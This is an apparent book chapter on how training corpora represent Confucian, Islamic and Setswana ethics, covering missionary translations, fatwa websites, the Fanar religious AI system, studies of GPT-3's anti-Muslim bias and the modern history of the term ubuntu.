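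Newer free text does little to correct it. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) identifies government documents as an important source of newer public-domain text, since many enter the public domain automatically by law, but patents and regulations contain little about filial piety. Kandpal and colleagues also include recent textbooks from LibreTexts and Pressbooks, but editors of open textbooks need translations they can reprint, which is why Legge's translation follows Kwon's introduction. Kandpal and colleagues say their collection poorly represents several kinds of text, including personal blogs, where somebody like the aunt might write.

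The Common Pile could thus include Legge from Project Gutenberg, Wikisource and a modern textbook. Counting these copies would exaggerate how often a model trains on his translation, because Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams, or runs of 20 words. A plain reprint should be removed, though a copy with enough other text around it may remain. They also repeated their smaller sources about six times in a training run of a trillion tokens, but even six passes over the roughly 30,000 words of the English *Analects* make up a tiny part of such a run. Other Victorian books, and later writers who quote Legge, probably affect a model more than his translation alone.

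The tilt should also be weaker in models trained on copyrighted books. Langlais and colleagues note that many models were trained on Books3, a collection of digitized books that went offline after a copyright complaint. The training data for such models may well include several modern translations of 12.1, but outsiders can rarely check.

### Whether the Jesuits invented Confucius

Europeans had been translating Confucius for more than 160 years when Legge sailed. In *Manufacturing Confucianism*, Lionel Jensen (1998), an American historian of China, argues that Catholic missionaries of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, most of them Jesuits, largely invented the Confucius now known as a philosopher, statesman and saint. They invented him for the ancient tradition of the *ru*, the scholars who preserved the classics and the rites. The missionaries presented themselves as native defenders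 of his teaching, and in 1687 they introduced him to European scholars in a Latin volume, *Confucius Sinarum Philosophus*.

Jensen also argues, according to the publisher's summary reproduced by the American bookseller Powell's, that Chinese intellectuals in the early twentieth century relied on the Jesuits' Confucius to create a new, cosmopolitan Chinese culture. If he is right, some of what Chinese writers now say about Confucius as insiders began as an outsider's account, and sorting texts by the author's background would not reveal this.

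Part of Jensen's case depends on the name "Confucius", the Latin form of *Kongfuzi*. Jensen took *Kongfuzi* to be a Jesuit coinage, since Chinese scholars normally wrote *Kongzi*. Nicolas Standaert, a Jesuit and historian of Christianity in China, replied in *The Jesuits Did NOT Manufacture "Confucianism"* (1999). In a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, Angelini refers readers to Standaert for the detailed case against Jensen on the name, and quotes a later report that *Kongfuzi* already existed in popular literature, where uneducated people used it as a sign of respect. If so, the Jesuits would have taken the name from ordinary Chinese speakers.

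This badly weakens the claim that the Jesuits invented the name, but they could have borrowed it and still invented the figure. But they were not working alone. Dijkstra and Weststeijn found that the first *Analects* in a European language was a Dutch one, which Pieter van Hoorn printed in Batavia (now Jakarta) in 1675, twelve years before the Latin volume. They describe the European image of Confucius as the work of people from several churches, who also drew on Asian expertise.

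Confucians had been remaking Confucius since antiquity. Eno reports that modern scholars think different branches of his school compiled the *Analects* over two or three centuries, and that they trust little of it as a record of what he said. He compares the book to the Gospels. So the missionaries had no first-hand account of Confucius to replace. Jensen's thesis is easier to defend in a narrower form, that missionaries shaped how Europeans pictured the tradition, including the habit of naming it after one man. The Chinese word *ru* does not refer to Confucius.

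### The Chinese-language web

A model trained on Chinese pages can learn about Confucian ethics without Legge's translations. The Chinese-language web is enormous, and people who grew up with the culture write most of it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, for example, keeps Chinese pages alongside English ones. Even the Chinese Text Project's page for *Yong Ye*, another book of the *Analects*, lets readers choose a modern Chinese rendering instead of Legge's English. If the only problem with accounts of Confucian ethics were that foreigners wrote them, adding Chinese text should largely fix it.

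But people who grew up in China do not necessarily live by Confucian ethics. In 1974, during the campaign to criticise Lin Biao and Confucius, Communist Party newspapers attacked the phrase *ke ji fu li*, which Lin, the disgraced former defence minister, had written out in calligraphy. They denounced it as a programme for restoring a slave society. The writers were Chinese and could read the line in the original, but their account was as hostile as any missionary's.

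The Chinese government now praises Confucius as part of the national heritage, and schoolchildren memorise passages from the *Analects*. This produces a great deal of study material that gives the classical line, a modern paraphrase, and then the meaning to reproduce in an exam. People from within the culture write it, but it reads like an encyclopedia and addresses nobody in particular. How much a model gains from reading Chinese depends on how much of the Chinese web is advice between people who try to live by these ideas, rather than textbook or official prose, and that proportion is not known.

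Exams have long influenced what Confucians wrote down. According to a summary in the British Council's library catalogue, advisers to the Yuan dynasty (1279–1368) persuaded its Mongol rulers to limit the civil service examinations to four Confucian books, including the *Analects*, and a set of court-approved commentaries. Zhu Xi's commentary, which was central to that set, is clearly an insider's text, and for centuries the state also used it to judge exam answers. Lincoln's warning about the dominant fraction of a culture applies well here, because the candidates were all men, while wives and daughters-in-law did much of the daily work of looking after parents.

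Families argue in Chinese online about care homes, money and whose turn it is to visit. Many of these arguments happen on apps such as WeChat, which public web crawlers largely cannot access.

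## Islamic ethics online: fatwa sites, news reports and encyclopedias

Muslims who are unsure whether a loan or a care home is permissible often ask a jurist, and many jurists publish their answers, called fatwas, on open websites. A fatwa usually addresses one person's circumstances, so it is closer to a relative's advice than to an encyclopedia entry. Islamic ethics therefore has a great deal of public advice by practitioners in English, which Confucian ethics largely lacks. How much a model learns from this advice depends on how much other text about Islam is in its training data and on which jurists run the largest sites.

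### Religious sites in the web collections

In April 2023 the Washington Post article *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart*, by Kevin Schaul, Szu Yu Chen and Nitasha Tiku, ranked the websites in C4, a filtered English snapshot of Common Crawl from 2019 that Google and Meta had used to train models. Of the 20 largest religious sites, 14 were Christian, two Jewish and one Muslim. The largest Christian site, which belongs to an evangelical church in California, ranked 164th overall. None of the 25 largest websites in C4 was religious, but they included English Wikipedia and eleven newspapers, magazines and broadcasters, one of which was Al Jazeera.

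The ranking is consistent with the view that news sites and encyclopedias supply much of the English text about Islam, but it can't show how much. Most *New York Times* articles are about other subjects, and a list of 20 sites leaves out thousands of small mosque websites. It's also not obvious that one Muslim site in 20 is too few, since Muslims are a minority in most countries where people write mainly in English.

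*Leveraging Domain Adaptation and Data Augmentation to Improve Qur'anic IR* (2023) describes an effort to collect Islamic text in English for a Qur'an search tool. The researchers found less than they needed, about 47 million words in total. Books by Islamic scholars supplied 28 million of these, Wikipedia 5.6 million, journals on subjects such as Islamic banking 5.5 million, and online fatwas 4.8 million. A keyword search of Common Crawl, followed by filtering, added just 2.5 million. Practitioners probably wrote most of this corpus, but only because its developers sought out their books. Even in this collection, Wikipedia supplied more text than the fatwas.

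Arabic text should help, as Chinese text does for Confucian ethics, but there is much less of it. *Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Qatari AI system, reports that English makes up 46% of the text on the web and Arabic about 0.5%, although more than 400 million people speak Arabic. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) sorts a large Arabic web corpus by topic and puts 14.1% of it under News and 8.5% under "Sensitive Subjects", a category it links to religious and political writing. The labels are public so that other developers can leave out whole categories. Anyone who dropped "Sensitive Subjects" might lose sermons along with political polemic.

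*Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023) examines a collection of 3.5 million Arabic news articles, about 1.5 million of which came from international outlets or from outlets in non-Arab countries, such as Reuters, the BBC and CNN. Many writers for these outlets' Arabic services are presumably Muslims, but their job is to report the news, not to advise fellow believers.

In smaller languages, the religious text that developers find is mostly Christian. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 language-script pairs and finds that 70% get more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly from the Bible. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) cites an earlier audit of a 498-language dataset that found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 languages and reported none for the Qur'an. Missionaries translate the Bible to spread it, whereas Muslims recite the Qur'an in Arabic whatever language they speak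 at home, and traditionally regard a translation as an interpretation. So even when most speakers of a language are Muslim, a model may learn it largely from Christian scripture.

### A mortgage at interest in four texts

Suppose a Muslim couple in Rotterdam are renting and want to buy a flat for themselves and their three children. They want to know whether they may take out a mortgage, because the bank charges interest and the Qur'an forbids *riba*, which translators render as "usury" or "interest".

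A typical news report, invented here as an example, might open with a family like theirs, explain that sharia bans interest, estimate how many Muslim households this keeps from buying a home, and quote a bank that has launched an alternative. The couple would learn that the ban makes it hard to buy a home, which they already knew. An encyclopedia entry, also invented, would give them more information, all of it correct. It might define *riba* as an unjustified increase in a loan or exchange, cite the verses, and report that most modern jurists count bank interest as *riba* while a minority limit the term to exploitative lending. It might also describe *murabaha*, in which the bank buys the house and resells it to the customer at a higher price in instalments, and mention that some scholars permit mortgages in Europe on grounds of necessity.

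IslamQA, a website that the Syrian-born cleric Muhammad Salih al-Munajjid founded in Saudi Arabia in the 1990s, forbids interest-bearing home loans in its answers to Muslims in the West. The argument starts from the Qur'an, which warns those who persist in *riba* (interest) of war from God and his Messenger, and from a well-known hadith, a report of the Prophet's words, in which Muhammad curses both those who pay it and those who receive it. On this view, the prohibition applies equally in non-Muslim countries. Necessity can lift a prohibition, so a starving man may eat carrion, but a family that can rent has no such need. Answers of this kind often add a promise that God will provide for anyone who gives something up for his sake.

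The European Council for Fatwa and Research, a body of Muslim scholars then led by the Egyptian jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi, came to a different conclusion in October 1999. It reaffirmed that bank interest is forbidden, and urged Muslims to look for alternatives such as *murabaha* and to press European banks to offer them. Where there was no alternative, the majority of the council allowed a mortgage on a house for the buyer and his household to live in, provided that he owned no other house and had no surplus wealth to buy one by other means.

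The majority argued first that a pressing need can count as a necessity, and that a family needs a home of its own. It reasoned that tenants pay rent for years, and into old age, without owning anything, that a landlord may evict a family with many children, and that owners can settle near a mosque and an Islamic school. Second, the council relied on Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of the Hanafi school of law, and other early jurists who allowed Muslims in non-Muslim lands to make certain contracts that Islamic law forbids elsewhere. Critics object that renting meets the need, and that the early jurists had in mind Muslims who gain from such contracts, not those who pay interest under them.

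The encyclopedia entry keeps the prohibition, the verses and, in a single word, the argument from necessity. It leaves out the landlord, old age and the curse on the payer, the reasons that might sway the couple either way. It also omits the council's conditions. If the couple already own a flat in Rabat, the 1999 ruling does not cover them, but they would learn from the entry only that some scholars permit mortgages. The news report keeps the years of rent as a hardship but leaves out the legal argument that makes hardship a reason to permit a mortgage.

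Still, an outsider with more space can explain both sides. In *The Social Construction of Sharia* (2004), the scholar Alexandre Caeiro examines the council's ruling together with the dispute that followed it. A couple who read his article would understand both sides better than from either ruling alone, though they would still have to decide whose judgement to trust.

### One fatwa site among many schools

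Sunni Muslims recognise four main schools of law, and Shiites generally follow the rulings of a senior living cleric. IslamQA belongs to the Salafi movement, which takes the first generations of Muslims as its model and draws heavily on scholars of one Sunni school, the Hanbali. The site publishes thousands of numbered answers in a uniform format and more than a dozen languages, so a crawler can collect them easily. A developer counting the tokens about Islam written by practitioners would be right to include them all. But a Muslim in Bradford who follows the Hanafi school, another of the four, might disagree with many of the answers, and even the Saudi authorities blocked the site for issuing fatwas without official approval.

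Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the most widely followed Shiite cleric in Iraq, gives a third answer about the mortgage. He holds that a Muslim in the West may take the money from a non-Muslim bank if he does not intend it as a loan, even though he knows the bank will make him repay it with interest. Neither Sunni ruling contains this reasoning, so a model that had learned from both might miss it while seeming to know the whole range of Muslim opinion.

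Salafis are not the only Muslims who consider bank interest forbidden. In 1985 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, whose members come from many Muslim countries, ruled that it is *riba*. A model trained mainly on IslamQA would therefore probably give the majority view of interest correctly, but wrongly present it as the only Islamic answer to the couple's question. Such a lean is hard to detect by counting websites. The similarly named islamqa.org, for instance, collects answers from muftis of several schools, many of them Hanafi.

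### Said's *Orientalism* and Lewis's reply

The best-known argument that outsiders have misrepresented Islam, Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), predates the web. Said, a Palestinian-American literary scholar, argued that European scholars, novelists and officials had created an "Orient" that was unchanging, irrational and unable to speak for itself, which made European rule over it seem natural. He argued that this picture lasted because writers relied on earlier writers more than on the people they described, so claims gained authority by repetition. One of his examples is Kuchuk Hanem, an Egyptian courtesan whom the French novelist Gustave Flaubert met in 1850. She became an influential image of the Oriental woman, although readers knew her only through Flaubert's writing.

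If Said was right that the writers he describes repeated one another's claims in new words, removing duplicates from training data will not solve the problem, because a model would still train on every version.

The historian Bernard Lewis, whom Said had attacked, replied in *The Question of Orientalism* (1982) that Europeans had begun to study Arabic centuries before they could rule Arabs, and that German scholars were among the field's leaders in the nineteenth century although Germany had no Arab colonies. Said had largely left the Germans out. Lewis opened his essay with a parody in which Greek patriots denounce foreign classicists for studying ancient Greece. Said answered that he had acknowledged the German omission in his book and that Lewis was presenting scholarship as neutral to hide its politics.

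Lewis's German examples count against Said's claim about motives, but much less against his claim about repetition, since a disinterested scholar can also copy a mistaken predecessor. The parody also does not work against Said, who came from a Christian family and explicitly rejected the idea that only Muslims may write about Islam. The Syrian philosopher Sadiq al-Azm (1981) made a criticism that is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to correct outsiders' text by adding practitioners' text. He argued that some Arab writers had accepted the picture of a fixed Eastern character and merely praised what Europeans had condemned. Similarly, a Muslim's web page on what Islam has always taught can obscure the dispute over mortgages as thoroughly as a newspaper does.

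### GPT-3 and the association with violence

OpenAI researchers found signs of both believers' and reporters' vocabulary in the company's language model GPT-3. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they had the model continue openings such as "Christians are" 800 times for each of five religions and atheism. "Ramadan", "prophet" and "mosque" appeared more often with Islam than with the other groups, as did "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist", which were among the 40 words most favoured for Islam.

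Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou tested this association more directly in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021). They gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations involved violence, far more than when they named another religious group. The weapons and settings varied, so the model was not just repeating a few headlines. In a separate analogy test, GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. When they put a favourable statement about Muslims before the opening, using the six most effective adjectives, violent continuations fell to 20%, still above the rate for the other groups. News coverage is a likely source of the association, but they did not trace it to any particular training text.

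Babak Hemmatian, Razan Baltaji and Lav Varshney repeated the test in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023). InstructGPT, a successor that OpenAI had trained to avoid toxic answers, produced few violent continuations and showed only a weak bias against Muslims. When the researchers replaced the religious labels with common names associated with each religion, violent continuations became several times more frequent, and the bias against Muslims was clear. The newer ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias with both labels and names.

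Using names instead of the label "two Muslims" increased the violence, which suggests that the label's association with outsiders' text is not the whole explanation. Muslims writing for one another have little reason to call two acquaintances "two Muslims", so the label might steer a model towards text by outsiders. If this were the only cause, names should have reduced the violence. The ChatGPT of 2023 is several generations old, however, and researchers now test for more than violence. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), for example, covers 14 religious groups and treats Sunni and Shiite Muslims separately.

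### Questions to ChatGPT and Qatar's Fanar

ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests related to religion each week, according to an OpenAI analysis that RELEVANT's *ChatGPT Gets More Than 70 Million Religion Questions a Week* dates to 8 October 2026. About 45% of the requests, or more than 31 million a week, concern Islam, compared with 34% for Christianity, 4% for Hinduism, 2% for Judaism and 1% for Buddhism. Islam's share is well above Muslims' share of the world's population, which is about a quarter.

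The analysis covers September 2025 to September 2026. Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT’s Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* reports that, across all religions, about 22 million weekly requests concern the study of religious texts, 16 million concern customs and holidays, and a similar number concern beliefs and spiritual guidance. A request about Islam may come from a believer, a student or a journalist. Such requests rise during Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, which suggests that many come from people who observe these occasions. OpenAI's researchers say that AI should not become an arbiter of religious truth, but a plain yes or no from ChatGPT to the couple in Rotterdam would in effect endorse one of the rulings over another.

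The Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, developed the AI system Fanar with sponsorship from Qatar's communications ministry. The 2025 version sent questions about Islam to a separate retrieval system, which searched a database of selected Islamic texts for the 20 closest passages and kept the best four. The language model then answered from those four. This method draws on practitioners' writing, so the answers depend less on the balance of the pretraining data.

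It also gives great influence to whoever fills the database. Abbas and colleagues describe its contents as "curated texts from Islamic literature" and, in their overview, as material from "authoritative websites". They state that the institute did all the design and development, so its staff presumably chose the authorities. The team also made religious judgements for the image generator. They wrote preferences, such as that Muslims should not drink alcohol, and trained the generator to favour pictures that fit. For general facts, by contrast, the platform checked its answers against Wikipedia.

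*Fanar 2.0* (2026) includes a more elaborate Islamic component, Fanar-Sadiq. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the component first classifies each question and then chooses a tool. It copies Qur'anic verses word for word from a database, and calculates inheritance shares and *zakat*, the obligatory alms, by fixed Sunni rules. Where the Sunni schools disagree about an inheritance, the calculator shows the competing results side by side, such as the Hanafi division and the majority's. For questions of Islamic law, such as the one about the mortgage, the system retrieves documents, and its instructions require the model to state the scope of a ruling and the assumptions behind it.

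The developers compared the system with other models on five sets of questions. These are three of the five, along with the overall average:

| Questions | Fanar-Sadiq | Fanar's language model alone | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions on Islam | 65.4% | 48.2% | 51.2% | 56.6% |
| Fatwa-style questions, mainly on finance | 65.1% | 44.5% | 63.6% | 67.0% |
| Inheritance problems | 72.2% | 63.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
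| Average of all five sets | 76.5% | 62.4% | 77.1% | 79.6% |

Retrieval and the other tools made the system much better than Fanar's own model, but not better overall than the best general models, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones. Abbas and colleagues think the inheritance score is low partly because the test is multiple-choice, so the system can calculate the shares correctly and still pick the wrong option. People have used Fanar-Sadiq about 1.9 million times in less than a year, and 77.4% of the 6,441 ratings were favourable.

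The scoring favours settled questions. Another language model, GPT-4.1, compares each response in the fatwa-style set with a reference answer. The developers concede that this kind of judging can miss legitimate disagreement between scholars. If the reference answer were that mortgages are forbidden, a system that correctly set out the European Council's ruling and its conditions could be marked wrong.

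## Badimo and ubuntu: two southern African moral terms in missionary and academic print

British missionaries chose the words of the older Bibles in Setswana, the language of several million Batswana in South Africa and Botswana. These Bibles came to use *badimo*, the word for ancestors, where English Bibles have "demons". Bible translations supply much of the web text in smaller languages, so a developer who adds Setswana pages because outsiders wrote most of the English ones on Batswana ethics may still be adding outsiders' descriptions. By contrast, nearly all writers on *ubuntu*, a term for humaneness from the related Nguni languages such as Zulu and Xhosa, admire it. But much of their writing is academic English, and both African and foreign philosophers argue about the term's meaning.

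### Ancestors in place of demons

In 1995 Musa Dube, a biblical scholar at the University of Botswana, was reading Matthew 15 with Batswana women for her fieldwork. In this chapter a mother begs Jesus to heal her daughter, who is tormented by a demon. In the Setswana translation, the daughter suffers from *badimo*, the word for ancestors. Dube checked the other New Testament passages in which Jesus casts out demons and found ancestors there too. In Mark 5 a host of demons called Legion leaves a man and drowns in a lake, so Setswana readers saw Jesus drown the ancestors. She published the finding in *Consuming a Colonial Cultural Bomb* (1999) and later retold it in *The Bible in the Bush*.

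Her text was the 1908 Bible, Alfred Wookey's revision of an older missionary translation. It is still widely used, according to tips.translation.bible, a website that collects notes on how Bibles translate particular words. An edition code on the bible.com page *MATHAIO 1:21* suggests that the 1908 text is also online.

To those who honour them, *badimo* are dead relatives who still belong to the family. The 1951 edition of the letters of the missionaries Robert and Mary Moffat describes each family as living under the protection of its ancestors in the male line, with prayers and sacrifices on important domestic occasions. Mothoagae (2018), in *The reordering of the Batswana Cosmology in the 1840 English-Setswana New Testament*, quotes this description and adds that the ancestors spoke to the community through diviner-healers. Dube (2015) explains in *Translating Cultures* that Batswana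 judged people by how they lived with their family, their community, the land, the ancestors and God. Doing wrong meant damaging one of these relationships, and a ritual of reconciliation could repair it. *Badimo* is a moral term, much as "parents" is in Confucian ethics, because it names people to whom one owes something.

Suppose two brothers in Serowe, a town in Botswana, have not spoken since their father's funeral. Their uncle tells them that their father can see how they are behaving, and he makes them slaughter a goat and eat it together. In the older use of the word, the brothers are making peace with their *badimo* as well as with each other. The 1908 gospels use the same word for demons, which turns a good son's duty to his *badimo* into the offence of feeding demons.

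Dube thinks this translation helped the missionaries preach. In 1842 Robert Moffat complained that when he tried to convince the Batswana that they were sinners, they replied that there was not a sinner in the tribe. People with no idea of inborn sin had no need of a saviour, and a Bible that classed their ancestors with devils gave them something to repent of. But this is an inference about motive, and the translators may simply have needed a word for harmful spirits and used the only word for spirits they knew.

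A language model learns a word from the words around it, and in these gospel passages *badimo* appears among words for illness, torment and driving out. A translation system that learned Setswana mainly from the 1908 New Testament might translate a woman's thanks to her *badimo* for a safe journey as thanks to her demons. Setswana newspapers and novels presumably use the word in other ways, so training on them would help. Whether current models make this mistake is an open question.

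### Moffat and his interpreters

The wording may go back further than Wookey. Moffat, a Scot whom the London Missionary Society sent to Africa in 1816, published the New Testament in Setswana in 1840 and the whole Bible in 1857. Mothoagae finds the form *badimoni* for "devils" in the 1840 text and focuses on 1 Corinthians 10, where Paul says that pagans offer their sacrifices to devils. Because the word is so close to *badimo*, Paul seems to be condemning the family's own offerings.

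*Badimoni* could also be borrowed from the English "demon", with the Setswana plural prefix *ba-* added. If so, its first readers might have heard a foreign word that happened to resemble *badimo*, and a later reviser would have equated the two. Dube did not have access to the 1857 Bible and could not say where the usage began. Mothoagae reads *badimoni* as a deliberate rewriting of *badimo*.

Whatever he intended, Moffat was badly placed to judge the word. According to Mothoagae, he had no training in Greek or Hebrew, so he worked from the King James Bible. Lubbe (2009), in *By Patience, Labour and Prayer*, reports that Moffat thought the Batswana had no compulsory reverence for their forefathers. He also depended for years on interpreters he considered ignorant. As an example of their blunders, he told his readers that one had translated "the salvation of the soul is a great and important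 subject" as "the salvation of the soul is a very great sack". Dube points out that *kgetsi*, the word for a sack, also means a court case or a weighty matter, so the interpreter had translated the sentence well and Moffat had misunderstood it.

Lubbe, a church historian, has a much higher opinion of Moffat's Bible, the first complete one in a sub-Saharan African language. Batswana walked as far as 100 kilometres to exchange a sheep or some spears for his Gospel of Luke, and Lubbe says that they still value the translation highly. But he also reports the judgement of Moffat's own son that it had at least one error on every page, and he attributes its success to the trust that the Moffats earned over nearly fifty years at their mission in Kuruman, in the north of today's South Africa. Readers may value a translation because of the people who brought it, so their esteem doesn't show that the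 translators understood the word for ancestors.

### Readers who corrected the text aloud

Literate Batswana objected to the missionaries' Setswana in letters written between 1883 and 1896 to *Mahoko a Becwana*, a newspaper that the London Missionary Society printed at Kuruman. The historians Part Mgadla and Stephen Volz translated a collection of these letters in 2006. One correspondent, Sekaelo Piti, called the language of the mission's books "an English Setswana". Moffat had left out or confused several consonants. Without its *h*, the verb *tlhola*, "create", becomes *tlola*, "jump", so in the first verse of Genesis God jumped the heavens and the earth. At a meeting in March 1889, the missionaries restored the *h* but rejected other corrections because they liked the old spelling and more people knew it.

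Sebotseng Loatile replied in 1890 that "when we read our Bible we change the letters with our mouths". Readers saw Moffat's spelling but said the word that Setswana speakers use. Because they made the correction only as they read, a developer who collects the printed Bible gets the uncorrected text.

The letters Dube quotes on the Bible's language are about spelling, and none contains a complaint about *badimo*. Her evidence on that word comes from women who led African Independent Churches, which Africans founded outside the missions' control, in the 1990s. These women used the Bible as a divining set to consult the ancestors about the troubles of the living, and they regarded both *badimo* and Jesus as powers for good. Their reading was bold, since Jesus drowns the ancestors in that Bible. Like Loatile's corrections, it was unwritten, and English readers know of it because a scholar recorded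 it.

The language of a text therefore doesn't prove whose account it gives. The 1908 Bible is in Setswana, but its use of *badimo* carries an outsider's judgement of Setswana religion. Dube, a Motswana, writes about a word from her own language in academic English. A pipeline that used language to separate insiders' accounts from outsiders' would misclassify both.

### Scripture as training text

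Setswana has more written text than most small languages, including newspapers and government documents. Scripture is available in many more languages than such texts are. *The eBible Corpus* (Åkerman, Baines and colleagues, 2023) collects 1,009 translations of all or part of the Bible in 833 languages from 75 language families. About a quarter are in languages of Papua New Guinea. The researchers, several of whom work for SIL International, an American organisation that supports Bible translation, built the corpus to help machines draft Bible translations in languages that have none.

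Their procedure puts each verse on its own line, so that line 500 of one file matches line 500 of every other, and strips out footnotes and cross-references. A Setswana edition with a note explaining that *badimo* normally means ancestors would lose that note, just as many free copies of Legge's *Analects* lack his notes. Many of the translations are incomplete, because translators usually start with the New Testament, often with Mark. The stories about demons are therefore among the first texts published in a language.

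In one test, Åkerman and colleagues train a system on Mark and have it translate Matthew. They score the result with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases the machine's version shares with an existing human translation. If the human translators had written "ancestors" for demons in both gospels, a system that repeated their choice would score higher than one that found a better word. Rewarding consistency with earlier translators is sensible for a Bible project, but less so for anyone who wants to learn what a community means by its words.

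None of this shows that the corpus contains the 1908 wording. The Setswana New Testament on eBible.org is a different text, published by Biblica in 1993, and may well translate "demons" differently.

A second large source was JW300, which Željko Agić and Ivan Vulić released in 2019. It holds around 100,000 sentences in each of some 300 languages, mostly from the Jehovah's Witnesses' magazines *Awake!* and *The Watchtower*. Masakhane, a network of African researchers who build language tools, trained translation models on it until 2023, when the network received legal advice that this breached copyright. According to *Modeling the Sacred*, the Jehovah's Witnesses refused Masakhane's request for permission. Withdrawing a corpus doesn't remove it from models already trained on it. Vukosi Marivate and colleagues had released PuoBERTa, a Setswana language model, in versions trained with and without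 JW300.

The magazines discuss *badimo* more directly than the Bible does. Jehovah's Witnesses teach that the dead are unconscious and that a spirit claiming to be an ancestor is a demon in disguise. If a model learned a southern African language from their magazines, its training data could therefore include explicit arguments, in fluent, modern prose, that *badimo* are demons.

For *Modeling the Sacred* (2024), Google researcher Ben Hutchinson looked at how his colleagues treat religious texts. He searched the main archive of research on language technology and found at least 1,920 results for "bible" and 291 for "quran". Of the 88 papers mentioning the Bible that he examined closely, 48% dealt with Indigenous languages. The papers that described the Bible mostly praised it as a convenient text that exists in many languages, and few mentioned that it was religious. Hutchinson asks researchers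 who work with sacred text to consult the communities concerned and to state their own religious position. He doesn't call for a ban, and he notes that some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive.

The dependence on scripture continued after his paper. Bible sites are the main source for many of the smaller languages in FineWeb2, released in 2025, and a developer who removed the Bible would often have little text left to train on in those languages.

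### African translators and African Christians

Africans contributed more to these translations than the missionaries' names suggest. Moffat had Batswana helpers from the beginning but seldom credited them. The Bible Society of South Africa published a new Setswana translation in 1970, and *Consuming a Colonial Cultural Bomb* reports that later Bibles and dictionaries moved away from the colonial wording as native speakers helped write them. Dube welcomes mother-tongue translators but worries that some have already absorbed the missionaries' view of their culture. That worry is hard to test, because she could attribute any translator's disagreement with her to the missionaries' influence.

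Most people in Botswana and South Africa are also Christians, and their Christianity is their own. Their arguments over custom go back to the letters in *Mahoko a Becwana*. In October 1883 Wookey, then its editor, denounced *bogadi*, the cattle that a bridegroom's family gives to the bride's, as a deed of darkness, and fifteen letters followed over the next seven years. Dube found Batswana on both sides. Morolong Monnaakanye agreed that *bogadi* was evil but observed that every believer took part in it. Baruni Makutle answered that Batswana did not buy people and had learned from Europeans that a person could be bought. In 1891 Joseph Molokwane cited Genesis against the missionaries and asked how anybody could sell a woman with a soul in the image of God.

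A developer could reasonably count all three men as practitioners. But Monnaakanye spoke from inside Setswana Christianity, and a page on which he called a custom heathen would not be a first-hand account of that custom. The same applies to a pastor in Gaborone today who calls *badimo* demons because his church does. He is an insider to one tradition and possibly an outsider to another that his grandmother kept, while Dube's church women lived by both. Labelling people only by nationality or mother tongue hides this difference, and so would assuming that every African Christian repeats missionaries' views.

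### How ubuntu became a philosophy

Dube sums up the Setswana view of a good life in the saying *motho ke motho ka batho*, "a human being is human through other human beings." Its Zulu form, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, is now the standard explanation of *ubuntu*, though people began using it that way more recently than most readers would guess.

*The Historical Development of the Written Discourses on Ubuntu* (2011), by the Danish scholar Christian Gade, traces the word in print back to 1846. In the texts he found from before 1950, *ubuntu* always meant a quality of a person, such as humanity, goodness or kindness. In the second half of the twentieth century, some authors began to use it for a philosophy, an ethic, a worldview or an African form of humanism. The Zulu writer Jordan Ngubane did so in the magazine *African Drum* in the 1950s, and in 1980 Stanlake and Tommie Marie Samkange published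 a book presenting *ubuntu* as an indigenous political philosophy for newly independent Zimbabwe. The earliest texts Gade found that use the proverb to explain *ubuntu* date from 1993 to 1995.

South Africa ended white rule in those years. The interim constitution of 1993 included the words "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation". In 1995, when the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty, Justice Yvonne Mokgoro explained *ubuntu* through the proverb. Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who chaired the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, then made the idea famous abroad. The phrase "I am because we are", which also appears on many English pages, comes from a 1969 book on African religions by the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti.

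Gade's dates apply to print. The proverb is older than 1993, and speakers may have connected it with the word for generations without anybody recording it. Europeans, many of them missionaries, wrote much of the early material, so it may be a better record of what they heard than of what people meant. Still, Gade's history casts doubt on any model or encyclopedia that gives the proverb as the ancient definition of *ubuntu*. The definition may be faithful to old beliefs, but the written evidence for its use as a definition begins around 1993.

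Living speakers also disagree about what ubuntu means. In a second article, *What Is Ubuntu?* (2012), Gade collected answers from South Africans of African descent. Some described ubuntu as a moral quality of a person, as the oldest texts do, and others as a philosophy or worldview in which people are interconnected. They also differed over who counts as a person in the proverb. Some said all human beings, while others said only black people, or only people who behave decently. The last answer fits everyday speech, in which someone can say that a cruel neighbour is not a person, but it is far from the universal goodwill described in English-language summaries.

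### Tempels and Hountondji on collective philosophy

The idea that a whole African people has a philosophy, which a scholar can extract from its language and customs, owes a great deal to Placide Tempels, a Belgian Franciscan missionary in the Congo who published *Bantu Philosophy* in 1945. "Bantu" is the name of a family of several hundred languages that includes Setswana and Zulu, though Tempels knew mainly the Luba of Katanga. He argued that Europeans think of things as beings that have force, while the Bantu think of being itself as force. In his account, God, the ancestors, the living, animals and plants form a hierarchy of forces that strengthen or weaken one another, and an act is evil if it reduces somebody's vital force. He placed the ancestors close to God and described them as giving life to their descendants, which restored much of the standing they had lost in the Setswana New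 Testament.

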